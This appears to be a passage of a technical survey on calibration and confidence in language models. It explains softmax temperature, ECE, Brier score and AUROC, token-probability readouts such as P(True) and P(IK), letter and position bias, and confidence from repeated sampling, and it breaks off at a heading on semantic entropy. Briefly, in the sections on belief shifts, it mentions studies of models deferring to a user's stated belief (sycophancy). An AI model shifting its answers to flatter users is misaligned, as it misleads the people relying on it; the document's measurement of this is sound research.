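# Calibration and confidence in language models: reading belief beyond the final answer

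## What a model's confidence is and what it means for it to be calibrated

A forecaster is calibrated when events happen as often as the forecaster's probabilities imply. If a meteorologist gives a 70% chance of rain on each of 100 days, it should rain on about 70 of them. Researchers apply the same standard to large language models, so about 70% of the answers a model gives with 70% confidence should be correct.

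Calibration matters because accuracy alone does not tell a user which answers to trust. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) compares two models that are each right 90% of the time. A user can catch many of the errors if a model's confidence drops on the questions it gets wrong, as it does for only one of the two; the other's wrong answers look just like its right ones. The paper also reviews the public technical reports and model cards of nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. It found dozens of capability and safety scores but no calibration figure, though it notes that it may have missed isolated cases.

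### From a distribution to one answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. Given a stretch of text, it computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. The higher the logit, the likelier the token is to come next. A function called the softmax then converts the logits into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zₖ is the logit of token k, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary so that the probabilities add up to 1. T is the temperature, which the user or operator chooses. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, consider T = 1 the least arbitrary value for inferring confidence from a model's output, because training normally uses it.

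To produce text, the software picks a token from the model's distribution. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. The software adds the chosen token to the text, and the model computes a new distribution for the next one. After "Who directed Fight Club?", this process may produce "David" and then "Fincher". Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, describe this kind of choice as a decision function, a rule that maps a whole distribution to a single output.

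Reducing a model's distribution over answers to a single answer discards most of the information in it. Suppose two models answer the same question with options A and B. One assigns 0.51 to A and 0.49 to B, and the other assigns 0.99 to A and 0.01 to B. Under greedy decoding, both print "A" every time, so they get the same accuracy score. Sampling once is not much better, since either distribution could produce a single "A".

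The difference is clearest in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities. For A against B, the log-odds are ln(0.51/0.49) = 0.04 in one model and ln(0.99/0.01) = 4.6 in the other. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) points out that at T = 1 the log-odds equal the difference between the two logits, because both probabilities come from the same softmax and the denominators cancel. If a sentence added to the prompt lowers the log-odds by 1 in each model, the probability of A falls from 0.51 to 0.28 in the nearly even model, and its answer changes to B. In the other model, the probability falls only from 0.99 to 0.97, and the answer remains A because the log-odds started much higher.

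Temperature acts on the same scale, because it divides every log-odds by T. With two options, a probability of 0.99 becomes 0.91 at T = 2 and 0.9999 at T = 0.5. In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) describe how the distribution flattens towards equal probabilities as the temperature rises and concentrates on the top option as it approaches zero. The order of the options never changes, so temperature can make a model look far more or less confident without changing its greedy answer.

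The meaning of a model's probabilities also depends on how it was trained. A base model has learned only to predict text. Post-training, which uses example responses and rewards, turns it into an assistant or a reasoning model. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) find in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that post-training often damages calibration. Wagner and Abend explain that the two kinds of training may call for different distributions, because text prediction rewards a model for matching the frequencies in its data, while a reward for good responses is highest when the model puts all the probability on the best response.

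Suppose a biased coin lands heads 60% of the time. A model of the coin should assign 0.6 to heads. A model rewarded for correct guesses should always guess heads, which makes it right 60% of the time; if it guessed heads on only 60% of tosses and tails on the rest, it would be right just 52% of the time. An output probability of 1.0 for heads can therefore be correct for the guessing task but a serious error for a model of the coin. Text adds further distortions because people don't write about events in proportion to how often they happen. Wagner and Abend conclude that a token probability can't be treated as the probability of an event in the world without further argument.

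### Three readouts

A readout is any fixed procedure that turns a model's output into a measure of its confidence. Research on language models mainly uses three, and Keeling and Street illustrate each with the example of who directed *Fight Club*.

Token confidence is the probability that the model assigns to the tokens of an answer, given the text before them. An example is the probability of "True" after "Fincher directed Fight Club. True or False?" Sampled confidence is the share of repeated samples whose answers have the same meaning. If 95 out of 100 samples name David Fincher, sampled confidence is 0.95. Stated confidence is the number or phrase, such as "75%", that a model writes when asked how sure it is.

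These readouts can disagree on the same question, and good calibration in one does not imply good calibration in the others. A claim that "the model is calibrated" is incomplete unless it names the readout.

### Measuring calibration

The formal definition in general use comes from work on image and text classifiers. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a network perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence level p between 0 and 1,

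P(answer is correct | confidence = p) = p

They compared a small network of an older design with a 110-layer one on a standard set of images. The larger network classified more images correctly, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy, while the older network's confidence and accuracy nearly matched. Five years later, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) compared confidence with accuracy in language models of up to 52 billion parameters. The largest were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, as long as the prompt showed the lettered options.

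No finite set of answers can check the definition at every value of p. Researchers therefore sort answers into bins of similar confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the size of the bins:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Bₘ is the set of answers in bin m, N the total number of answers, acc the accuracy and conf the mean confidence. Take 200 answers. A model gives 100 of them with confidence 0.9, and 75 of those are correct. It gives the other 100 with confidence 0.6, and 60 are correct. The gap is 0.15 in the upper bin and zero in the lower one, and each bin holds half the answers, so

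ECE = 0.5 × |0.75 − 0.90| + 0.5 × |0.60 − 0.60| = 0.075

The Brier score skips the bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence cᵢ and the outcome yᵢ, where yᵢ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/N) Σᵢ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

A lower Brier score is better, and a constant confidence of 0.5 scores 0.25 whatever the outcomes. Miscalibration and a failure to tell right answers from wrong ones both raise the score.

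AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as how often you would win a bet that a randomly drawn correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one.

AUROC = P(c⁺ > c⁻) + ½ P(c⁺ = c⁻)

Here c⁺ is the confidence of the correct answer, c⁻ is the confidence of the wrong one, and a tie counts as one half. The value is 0.5 at chance and 1 when confidence perfectly separates correct answers from wrong ones.

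The three measures can give conflicting results. Of the 200 answers in the example, 135 are correct, an accuracy of 67.5%. The table uses the same answers throughout and varies only their confidence, with a separate bin for each confidence value.

| Confidence attached to the 200 answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for one hundred (75 correct), 0.6 for the other hundred (60 correct) | 0.075 | 0.225 | 0.585 |
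| The same two groups, with 0.75 in place of 0.9 | 0 | 0.214 | 0.585 |
| 0.675 for every answer | 0 | 0.219 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 for every correct answer, 0.95 for every wrong one | 0.316 | 0.293 | 1 |

A model that gives every one of these answers a confidence of 0.675 is perfectly calibrated on them, but its scores don't help anyone decide which answers to check. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense describe this as a weakness of ECE, because a model can push ECE towards zero by reporting its overall accuracy as its confidence for every answer. *CALIBER* (2026), a paper on confidence before and after reasoning, reports AUROC alongside ECE and the Brier score for the same reason.

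Suppose instead that the model gives every correct answer a confidence of 0.99 and every wrong answer 0.95. A cut-off at 0.97 would remove all the errors, but a reader who took the confidences at face value would expect about 95% of the 65 wrong answers to be right. AUROC does not measure this miscalibration because it depends only on the order of the scores.

The original model's confidences of 0.9 and 0.6 carry some information about which answers are right, yet its Brier score is slightly worse than that of a constant 0.675. Its overconfidence worsens the score more than this information improves it. Replacing 0.9 with 0.75 removes the overconfidence and leaves the ranking of the answers unchanged.

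Another weakness of ECE is that its value also depends on the choice of bins. Kadavath and colleagues used ten bins with equal numbers of predictions, whereas *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026) uses ten bins of equal width for its main measure. Equal-width bins would put 0.99 and 0.95 together and lower the ECE in the table from 0.316 to 0.302. Since binning alone would cause this small change, small differences in ECE between papers may not reflect differences in calibration.

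### Confidence, accuracy and belief

How confident a model is, whether that confidence matches its accuracy, and whether it reflects a stable inner state are separate questions. A readout measures how confident the model is at a given temperature and with a given prompt. Calibration compares that readout with the model's accuracy. Neither establishes whether the model has a stable inner state that the number reflects. Keeling and Street cite a warning from earlier work that a model could produce calibrated numbers merely by imitating a calibrated speaker. Poor calibration does not rule out such a state either. The scores of 0.99 and 0.95 in the table are badly wrong as probabilities but still separate right answers from wrong ones without error.

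Even an accurate probability doesn't show how much new evidence would change it. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an observer who starts out treating every possible bias of a coin as equally likely. After k heads in n tosses, the observer should predict heads with probability (k + 1)/(n + 2), which is 0.5 after one head in two tosses and also after twenty heads in forty. One more head raises the prediction to 0.60 in the first case but only to 0.51 in the second.

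Measuring calibration requires many questions with known answers, because calibration compares a model's confidence with how often it is right. A single answer given at 70% confidence is either right or wrong, and neither result shows whether 70% was the proper figure. Measuring a shift in belief requires no known answers, because it compares the model only with itself. If a new paragraph in the prompt raises the probability of option A over option B from 0.6 to 0.8, the log-odds rise by 0.98, whether the question is about arithmetic, a political dispute or a future event.

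Yao and colleagues measure such shifts between a model's own answer and an option someone suggests to it. Their formula does not include the correct answer, although they use an answer key to select questions the model got right beforehand. *BASIL* (2025), a framework for studying how models defer to users, also tracks changes in the probability a model states, and reports a strong shift when the prompt includes the user's own belief. Judging whether a shift was justified requires a standard for how much the new information should have changed the model's confidence, as well as the size of the shift.

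To discuss what a model believes, we need an operational definition of belief that can be tested against the model's outputs. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) assume that a model's responses about an uncertain fact all reflect, with some noise, a single number between 0 and 1, which is its degree of belief, or confidence. They put the same case to a model in 16 ways, asking for probabilities, yes-or-no decisions and choices about bets. They then infer the number from some of the responses and check whether it predicts the others.

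The definition leaves open whether language models have mental states, which Keeling and Street consider plausible but unproven. It also allows for inconsistency, such as a model putting an event at 60% and then turning down a bet that would be favourable at that probability. Smolin and Wilder do not take one such mismatch as proof that no belief exists, since people's judgments also shift with the framing of a question. The test is how well the inferred number predicts a model's responses over many cases.

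## Confidence from the probabilities of answer tokens

Measuring token confidence doesn't require the model to state how sure it is. The simplest case is a multiple-choice question, where each possible answer is a single letter.

### Reading the answer slot

Kadavath and colleagues used a prompt that states the question, lists the options as (A), (B) and (C), and ends with "Answer:". The answer slot is the position that follows, where the answer begins. The researcher fixes the prompt, runs the model once and takes the logits of the option letters at the slot. A softmax over the letters alone turns the logits into confidences that add up to 1:

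c(k) = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), with j running over the option letters only

This denominator leaves out the probability on the rest of the vocabulary, which equals one minus the sum of the letters' probabilities under the full softmax. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call that sum the option mass in *Scoring the Wrong Question*.

Suppose the logits of A, B, C and D are 2, 4, 3 and 1. The last two columns of the table show two prompts in which the letters have these logits but the logits of the other tokens differ. The exponentials of all the logits in the vocabulary sum to 100 for one prompt and 10,000 for the other.

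| Option | Logit z | exp(z) | Confidence among the letters | Full probability, total 100 | Full probability, total 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 7.4 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.0007 |
| B | 4 | 54.6 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.0055 |
| C | 3 | 20.1 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.0020 |
| D | 1 | 2.7 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.0003 |
| All four | | 84.8 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.0085 |

The confidence in B is 0.64 for both prompts, but with the second prompt the model has less than a 1% chance of writing any of the four letters next. Only the option mass shows this.

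Guo, Zhang and colleagues found an extreme case of low option mass, the total probability on the permitted answers. They quoted a multiple-choice question, including its instruction to answer A, B, C or D, then asked the model how many of 100 readers would get it right. The permitted replies were 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the most probable first token was an answer letter for 118 of 120 prompts, because the model started by answering the quoted question. The median option mass on the five numbers was about 10⁻¹⁵. Renormalising still produced ordinary-looking forecasts, but across three Qwen3 models their AUROC was 0.49, no better than chance.

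The researchers then started the reply themselves with "Out of 100 such readers, about", so that a number had to come next. This raised the AUROC to 0.62. They treat a median option mass below 0.5 as a warning sign. A reading can be unusable even when the mass is high, because options that begin with the same token, such as a shared space, cannot be distinguished at the slot.

### Answers of several tokens

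Most answers are longer than a letter. To score a given answer, the software feeds its tokens to the model one at a time and records the probability of each, given the question and the answer's earlier tokens. *JET* (2026) sets out this procedure with the full vocabulary in every denominator and no sampling or change of temperature. Multiplying the recorded probabilities gives the sequence probability of an answer y with ℓ tokens to a question x:

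P(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_ℓ | x, y₁, …, y_ℓ₋₁)

Every factor is at most 1, so each additional token can only lower the product. Length-normalised likelihood offsets this by taking the geometric mean of the factors, which is the same as averaging their logarithms:

L(y | x) = P(y | x)^(1/ℓ) = exp[(1/ℓ) Σⱼ log p(yⱼ | x, y₁, …, yⱼ₋₁)]

A cheaper method reads only the first token's probability. The three scores can each favour a different answer. Suppose a question asks for a Latin American capital and every word is one token:

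| Answer | Token probabilities | First-token probability | Sequence probability | Length-normalised likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lima | 0.20 | 0.20 | **0.20** | 0.20 |
| Buenos Aires | 0.15, 0.98 | 0.15 | 0.147 | **0.38** |
| San Salvador | 0.30, 0.20 | **0.30** | 0.06 | 0.24 |

San Salvador has the highest first-token probability because "San" also begins San José and San Juan. Buenos Aires has the highest length-normalised score because "Aires" is almost certain to follow "Buenos". That near-certainty reflects how the name is spelled and is weak evidence that Buenos Aires answers the question. Only the sequence probability is the probability that the model writes a particular string. Length-normalised scores for different answers need not add up to 1, so they can rank answers, but using them as probabilities of being right requires a separate check.

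Real errors also show the limits of looking only at the first token. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) describes a model that writes "Adam Lambert" when the answer is Adam Smith, an error that begins only at the second token.

### One answer in several wordings

Another problem with sequence probability is that a model can divide its probability among several strings that express the same answer. Suppose a model asked for the capital of France gives "Paris" a probability of 0.45, "It's Paris" 0.35 and all wrong answers together 0.20. It will name Paris 80% of the time, but a readout that scores only the string "Paris" gives a confidence of 0.45.

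Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named this effect in *Surface Form Competition*. They note that when GPT-3 is asked for the most populous nation in North America, it gives "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but gives "U.S. of A.", a rarer wording of the same correct answer, a lower probability than "Canada".

The competition doesn't always change which option wins. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) points out that the top option still wins if the probability outside the listed options is smaller than the gap between the top two. If one option has 0.55, another has 0.30 and the remaining 0.15 is outside the list, the runner-up would reach only 0.45 even if all the missing probability belonged to it. But the confidence is still uncertain, since the leading answer's true share could be anywhere from 0.55 to 0.70.

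Holtzman and colleagues correct for wording by dividing an answer's probability by the probability of the same string after a short generic prompt:

score(y) = P(y | x) / P(y | generic prompt)

For a question that begins "The bar closed because", the generic prompt is simply "because". The logarithm of this ratio is a form of pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more likely the question makes the answer. They compared the scoring rules on 16 sets of questions. With the largest GPT-3, the ratio gave the best accuracy or tied for it on 62.5% of the sets, but each rule won somewhere:

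| Accuracy of the largest GPT-3 (%) | Sequence probability | Length-normalised | PMI ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA, science questions | 33.2 | 43.8 | **58.0** |
| HellaSwag, continuations of a passage | 57.6 | **77.2** | 53.5 |
| ARC Easy, school science questions | **73.5** | 67.0 | 63.3 |

Every column uses the same model, so the 25-point gap on OpenBookQA comes entirely from the readout. The ratio can exceed 1, so it can be used to choose an answer but not as a confidence.

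To test their explanation, the researchers reversed a set of questions about cause and effect so that the options came first and the model scored the same final words after each one. As reasons for the bar's closing, "it was 3 AM" and "it was 3:30 AM" had log-probabilities of about −16 and −20, so the first was about 55 times as probable. In the reversed version, the model gave "the bar closed" a log-probability of about −12 after either reason. If competition between wordings were the main factor limiting the accuracy of sequence probability, removing it should raise accuracy, but accuracy rose in only four of eight models and fell in three, including the largest. The less natural phrasing of the reversed questions may partly explain these results.

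### P(True) and P(IK)

Lettered options avoid the problem of wording, but someone has to supply them. Kadavath and colleagues extended the method to open questions by having the model write an answer and then judge it. The second prompt shows the question and the proposed answer, asks whether the answer is "(A) True" or "(B) False", and ends where the letter should come. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to (A). The model chooses between the same two letters however the proposed answer is worded.

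They tested base models with between 800 million and 52 billion parameters on trivia, arithmetic, missing words, maths problems and programming. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and mostly close to 0.5. Adding twenty examples improved it, mainly by improving calibration rather than the ranking of correct answers above incorrect ones. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before it judged one of them also helped, especially on short answers. The largest model's answers were correct far more often when P(True) was above 0.5 than they were overall.

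Replacing the last option of each multiple-choice question with "none of the above" lowered both accuracy and calibration, and even the largest model chose the new option too rarely. Good calibration over a list of options may therefore show only that a model can compare them, not that it can judge an answer on its own merits.

P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is the probability that the model will answer a question correctly, estimated before it proposes any answer. Kadavath and colleagues read it from a small extra output they added to the model, not from an answer token, and trained the whole network to predict whether it would answer correctly. They sampled 30 answers to each question at temperature 1. If 20 were correct, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labeled "I know" and 10 labeled "I don't know".

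The table gives the results for the 52-billion-parameter model after training on trivia alone and after training on the first four kinds of question.

| Test questions | Trivia only: AUROC | Trivia only: Brier | Four kinds: AUROC | Four kinds: Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Missing last word of a passage | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
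| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| Maths word problems | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

The model's ability to rank questions by whether it could answer them carried over to new tasks better than its calibration did. After training on trivia alone, it separated the arithmetic questions it could answer from those it couldn't better than it did for trivia, but its Brier score was worse on arithmetic. On the missing-word task, it gave consistently low confidence scores, and its Brier score was 0.431, much worse than the 0.25 it would have received by always giving 0.5.

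P(IK) also responded to information in the prompt. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, it rose from 18% to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article with the answer. To check whether P(IK) only measured how hard a question is for any model, the researchers trained two 12-billion-parameter models on different text and looked at trivia questions that only one of them answered correctly. One model's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the questions that only it got right and 0.408 on those that only the other got right. For the other model, the figures were 0.477 and 0.409. P(IK) therefore carried a little information about the particular model.

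Later work has shown that how well P(True) performs depends on which tokens are read and where. Guo, Zhang and colleagues examined lm-polygraph, a software library for estimating uncertainty, whose default version reads the probability of the word "True". The Qwen3 models they tested would have written a letter at that point, and "True" and "False" together had a median probability of about 10⁻⁷ or less. The default score was no better than chance on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, and worse than chance on trivia. Comparing the probabilities of (A) and (B) after a short opening phrase raised the AUROC to 0.632 on MMLU and 0.868 on trivia.

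Comparing "True" with "False" at the original position worked about as well, with values of 0.660 and 0.860. The probabilities of tokens the model almost never writes can therefore still give a usable ranking, although the forecasts of readers' success failed when the options had similarly little total probability. Only checking the scores against known outcomes can distinguish the two cases.

### Preferences for letters and positions

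The probability a model assigns to an answer letter partly reflects its bias toward the letter itself. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023) distinguishes token bias, which favors a letter such as A wherever it appears, from position bias, which favors an option because of its place in the list. It found that token bias was the main reason models favored certain options regardless of their content, and that position bias was less consistent across models and tasks.

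These preferences differ between models. In *SCOPE* (2025), the ChatGPT and Llama models chose the first of four options most often, while Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro leaned towards the last. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) found that some models avoid option D.

Letter preferences can distort answers most on hard questions. *Benchmarking and Mitigating MCQA Selection Bias of Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested models that answer questions about images. The models chose fairly evenly among the letters on easy questions, but on hard ones LLaVA-v1.5-13B defaulted to "A", even when the options were labeled from D to A. Its confidence in A on such questions would partly reflect a default it uses when it does not know the answer.

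Averaging the log-odds over both orders of the options can remove much of the bias. Suppose a model favours option X over option Y by 0.5 in log-odds on the content alone, and being listed first, as A, adds 1 to an option's log-odds. With X as A, the log-odds for X are 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, a confidence of 0.82. With X as B, they are 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, a confidence of 0.38. The average log-odds are 0.5, which gives a confidence of 0.62, the same as from the content alone. The bias cancels exactly only if the letter and its position add the same amount in both orders. With more than two options, the researcher has to rotate each one through every position.

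*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that larger models have less position bias and that adding "Let's think step by step" reduces it in almost all models. Worked examples had mixed effects, and one standard set of five made the bias worse in DeepSeek-V3.2 and two Qwen3 models. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, reports that neither step-by-step prompting nor telling the model that the options are in random order eliminates the bias.

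### When the first token is not the answer

Reading the probabilities of answer letters at the start of a reply made sense for base models. *Look at the Text* (2024) explains that early base models followed instructions so poorly that their free text was hard to interpret, so ranking the options by probability was the practical alternative. An assistant may start its reply with "Sure", a restatement of the question or a refusal instead of an answer letter.

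In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) gave six instruction-tuned models multiple-choice questions and compared the letter with the highest first-token probability with the option each model chose in its written answer. On MMLU, when the models were told to give only a single letter, the two disagreed on 51.4% of questions for the smallest Llama 2 chat model and 13.2% for the largest. The smallest model's accuracy was 41.0% when graded on its written answers and 34.9% when graded on its first-token probabilities. On survey questions about public issues, its mismatch rate reached 66.2%, and refusals explained only part of that.

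The format of the prompt could also largely determine the first-token choice. When the prompt contained a sample question with "Answer: C", the largest Llama 2 model's first-token choice was C about 85% of the time, while its written answers were spread more evenly. Telling the models to start with a letter reduced the disagreement for most of them but did not remove it.

These models are now old, and the size of the mismatch in current models can't be inferred from them, but the Qwen3 results show that the underlying problem remains. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) gives another example from an instruction-tuned Gemma 4 model with 31 billion parameters. On maths word problems, the model gave its top opening token a probability of 0.995, but it solved the problems almost equally often when forced to begin with one of its other top 20 tokens. The 0.995 measured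 confidence in how to begin the reply, not in the solution. If a model reasons before it answers, the probabilities at the answer slot depend on the reasoning it has already written.

### Measuring probabilities compared with asking

Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, asked whether questioning a model recovers the knowledge of language already contained in its probabilities. To test whether a model knows that "The keys to the cabinet" takes a plural verb, one can compare the probabilities of "are" and "is" as the next word, or quote the phrase and ask the model which word is most likely to come next. They scored both methods by token probabilities, so they compared two prompts rather than a probability and a stated number.

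Hu and Levy tested three Flan-T5 models and three versions of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on four tasks: predicting a sentence's last word, choosing the more plausible of two words, judging whether a sentence is good English, and choosing the better of two sentences. For each task, they measured the answer directly from the model's probabilities and also asked the model for it in three different ways. Direct measurement was best in nearly every case. The item-by-item correlation between the two methods weakened as the question moved further from next-word prediction. Hu and Levy conclude that a model's wrong answer when asked does not prove that it lacks the knowledge.

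*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song et al., 2025) repeated the comparison on 21 open models, and this time both methods reached high accuracy. If a model had special access to its own state, its answers should predict its own string probabilities better than those of a nearly identical model. The paper tested this and found no evidence that they did. High accuracy with both methods therefore doesn't establish that a model's answers report its string probabilities.

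By 2026, asking some models to judge sentences had become more accurate than comparing the probabilities they assigned to those sentences. *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (Pasternak, 2026) tested 17 models on 282 pairs of sentences that differ only in which word carries the stress. After "Who did Phil give a book to?", for example, "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" fits and "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" does not. Comparing the two sentences' probabilities beat chance in every model and worked better than asking in the smaller ones. In the larger Gemma 4 models, asking which sentence was better worked much better than comparing probabilities.

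Pasternak attributes this to models seldom writing capitals or italics for stress unprompted, which makes both sentences improbable and the difference between them hard to measure. When he replaced the usual markers with random symbols, accuracy fell proportionally more for comparing probabilities than for asking the model, as his explanation predicts. The probability of a string reflects how people normally write as well as what the model has learned about its meaning, which is also why "U.S. of A." gets a lower probability than "Canada".

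Direct measurement is also limited in practice because many companies do not provide the probabilities. Two days before a conference accepted Hu and Levy's paper, OpenAI removed the option to get the log-probability of any chosen token from one of its GPT-3.5 models. *MORABLES* (2025), which tests moral reasoning with fables, could get the 20 most likely tokens from GPT-4o but no probabilities from Claude 3.5, Gemini Flash 2.0 or the reasoning models it used. *GYROval* (2026) still describes option probabilities as rarely available from hosted models.

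A list of the 20 most probable tokens is usually enough to find the leading letter, but it is less useful for measuring how far behind another letter is. If A has a probability of 0.98, the twentieth token has 0.00002 and B is missing from the list, then B's probability is at most 0.00002. The log-odds of A over B are therefore at least ln(0.98/0.00002) = 10.8, but they could be 12 or 20. Adding text to the prompt could reduce that lead considerably before B appeared in the list.

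## Confidence from repeated sampling

Sampled confidence requires only a model's text output, so it works with hosted models whose token probabilities are unavailable. The researcher asks the same question N times at a stated temperature, groups the answers by meaning, and takes the largest group's share of the answers as the confidence. Suppose a model answers "What is the capital of Australia?" 20 times, and 14 answers name Canberra in some form, 5 name Sydney and 1 names Melbourne. The model's sampled confidence in Canberra is 14/20 = 0.70.

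Nakkiran and colleagues define the grouping as a function B that takes a question x and a generated text z and returns one of K classes. The probability of class k is the total probability of all the texts that B assigns to it:

π(k) = Σ P(z | x), over all texts z with B(x, z) = k

The model's confidence is the largest π(k), where π(k) is the probability that a sampled answer falls in class k. The share of samples in that class, nₖ/N, estimates π(k) without listing every text the model might write. Grouping also keeps different wordings from splitting an answer's probability, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" fall into the same class.

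### Deciding which answers mean the same

A rule or a second model has to group the answers. In *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) treat two answers as equivalent if each entails the other in the context of the question, and they check both directions with a small language model trained to recognise entailment. As replies to "What is the capital of France?", "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" entail each other, although "Paris" on its own entails nothing. Each new answer joins an existing group if it matches one member, and otherwise starts a new group.

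This procedure sometimes groups answers wrongly. The entailment model was right 92.7% of the time on trivia and 95.5% on questions about a passage when checked against 300 hand-labelled answers. Splitting one meaning into two groups can make the language model look less confident than it is, while merging two meanings can make it look more confident.

In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. It answered "1998" once and "1 October 1998" twice. The method put these answers in two groups because the full date entails the year but not the reverse. The largest group had only 2/3 of the answers, although all three agreed on the year. Whether this split is an error depends on how precise an answer the question calls for.

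Multiple-choice answers can be compared without judging their meaning, but the software still has to find the chosen letter in each reply. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) reports that one model appeared to give 20 distinct answers on a test with four options, but only four remained after replies that matched none of the options were excluded.

### Majority voting

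Sampling became popular as a way to raise accuracy. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, had models write out their reasoning before each answer and sampled 40 such responses per question. Their method, self-consistency, ignores the reasoning and chooses the most frequent final answer:

â = argmaxₐ Σᵢ 1(aᵢ = a)

The indicator 1(aᵢ = a) is 1 if sample i gives answer a and 0 otherwise. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, voting raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM from 56.5% with one greedy answer to 74.4%. The share of samples agreeing with the winning answer also correlated strongly with accuracy, and the paper proposed using low agreement as a sign that a model is unsure.

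Weighting each sample's vote by its token probabilities adds little. PaLM scored 74.1% when votes were weighted by length-normalised likelihood. The weighting had little effect because PaLM gave its different responses similar likelihoods. Althoubi tried seven ways of weighting votes by confidence on eight open models and five benchmarks. None of the 280 combinations beat a plain count after a correction for the number of tests, and weighted and plain votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time.

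### How many samples are enough

A share based on a few samples is imprecise. If the true probability of an answer is p, the standard error of its share in N independent samples is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / N)

With 14 of 20 samples agreeing, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 20) = 0.10. A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors to each side, so the estimate is 0.70 ± 0.20. The model's true confidence could plausibly be anywhere from 0.50 to 0.90. Halving the margin takes four times as many samples:

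| Margin around a share of 0.70 (95% interval) | Samples needed |
|---|---|
| ± 0.20 | about 20 |
| ± 0.10 | about 80 |
| ± 0.05 | about 320 |
| ± 0.02 | about 2,000 |
| ± 0.01 | about 8,100 |

Detecting a change takes even more samples, because the estimates before and after it both contain sampling error. If adding a sentence to the prompt raises the true probability of an answer from 0.70 to 0.75, a researcher needs about 1,250 samples from each version of the prompt for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

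The formula fails when every sample agrees, because it gives an error of zero even though an answer with a true probability of 0.86 will appear in all 20 samples about 5% of the time. Unanimous samples can also hide large shifts in log-odds. A fall in probability from 0.99 to 0.97 lowers the log-odds by 1.1, but 20 samples will all agree 82% of the time at 0.99 and 54% of the time at 0.97.

The largest share is also biased upwards when two answers are almost equally likely, because chance usually puts one of them ahead. If a model is evenly split between two answers, the largest share in ten samples averages 0.62.

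### Why temperature matters

At a temperature of 1, with no restrictions on sampling, each text appears with the probability the model assigns it. The shares therefore approach π(k) as the number of samples grows. At any other temperature, the shares estimate a flatter or more concentrated distribution.

Lowering the temperature can even change which meaning is most probable, because it shifts probability towards the most likely single wording, even if another meaning has more probability in total. Suppose a model gives two wordings of "Paris" a probability of 0.3 each and "Rome" 0.4, and each wording is a single token. At T = 1, "Paris" is the more probable meaning, with a total of 0.60. At T = 0.25, each wording's probability is proportional to the fourth power of its original value, so "Rome" becomes more probable, with 0.61.

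Nucleus sampling, another common setting, keeps only the most probable tokens that together reach a threshold such as 0.9. If the top token has probability 0.92, it passes the threshold alone and the model picks it every time. An alternative with probability 0.08 never appears, so the sampled confidence is 1.

The sampling settings that best separate right answers from wrong ones may still differ from those that reproduce the model's distribution. Kuhn and colleagues got their highest AUROC at T = 0.5, where the answers were varied enough to reveal uncertainty but more accurate than at higher temperatures. Farquhar and colleagues sampled at T = 1 but also used nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.9 and kept at most 50 candidate tokens. Agreement rates measured under different settings are therefore not directly comparable.

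### Semantic entropy
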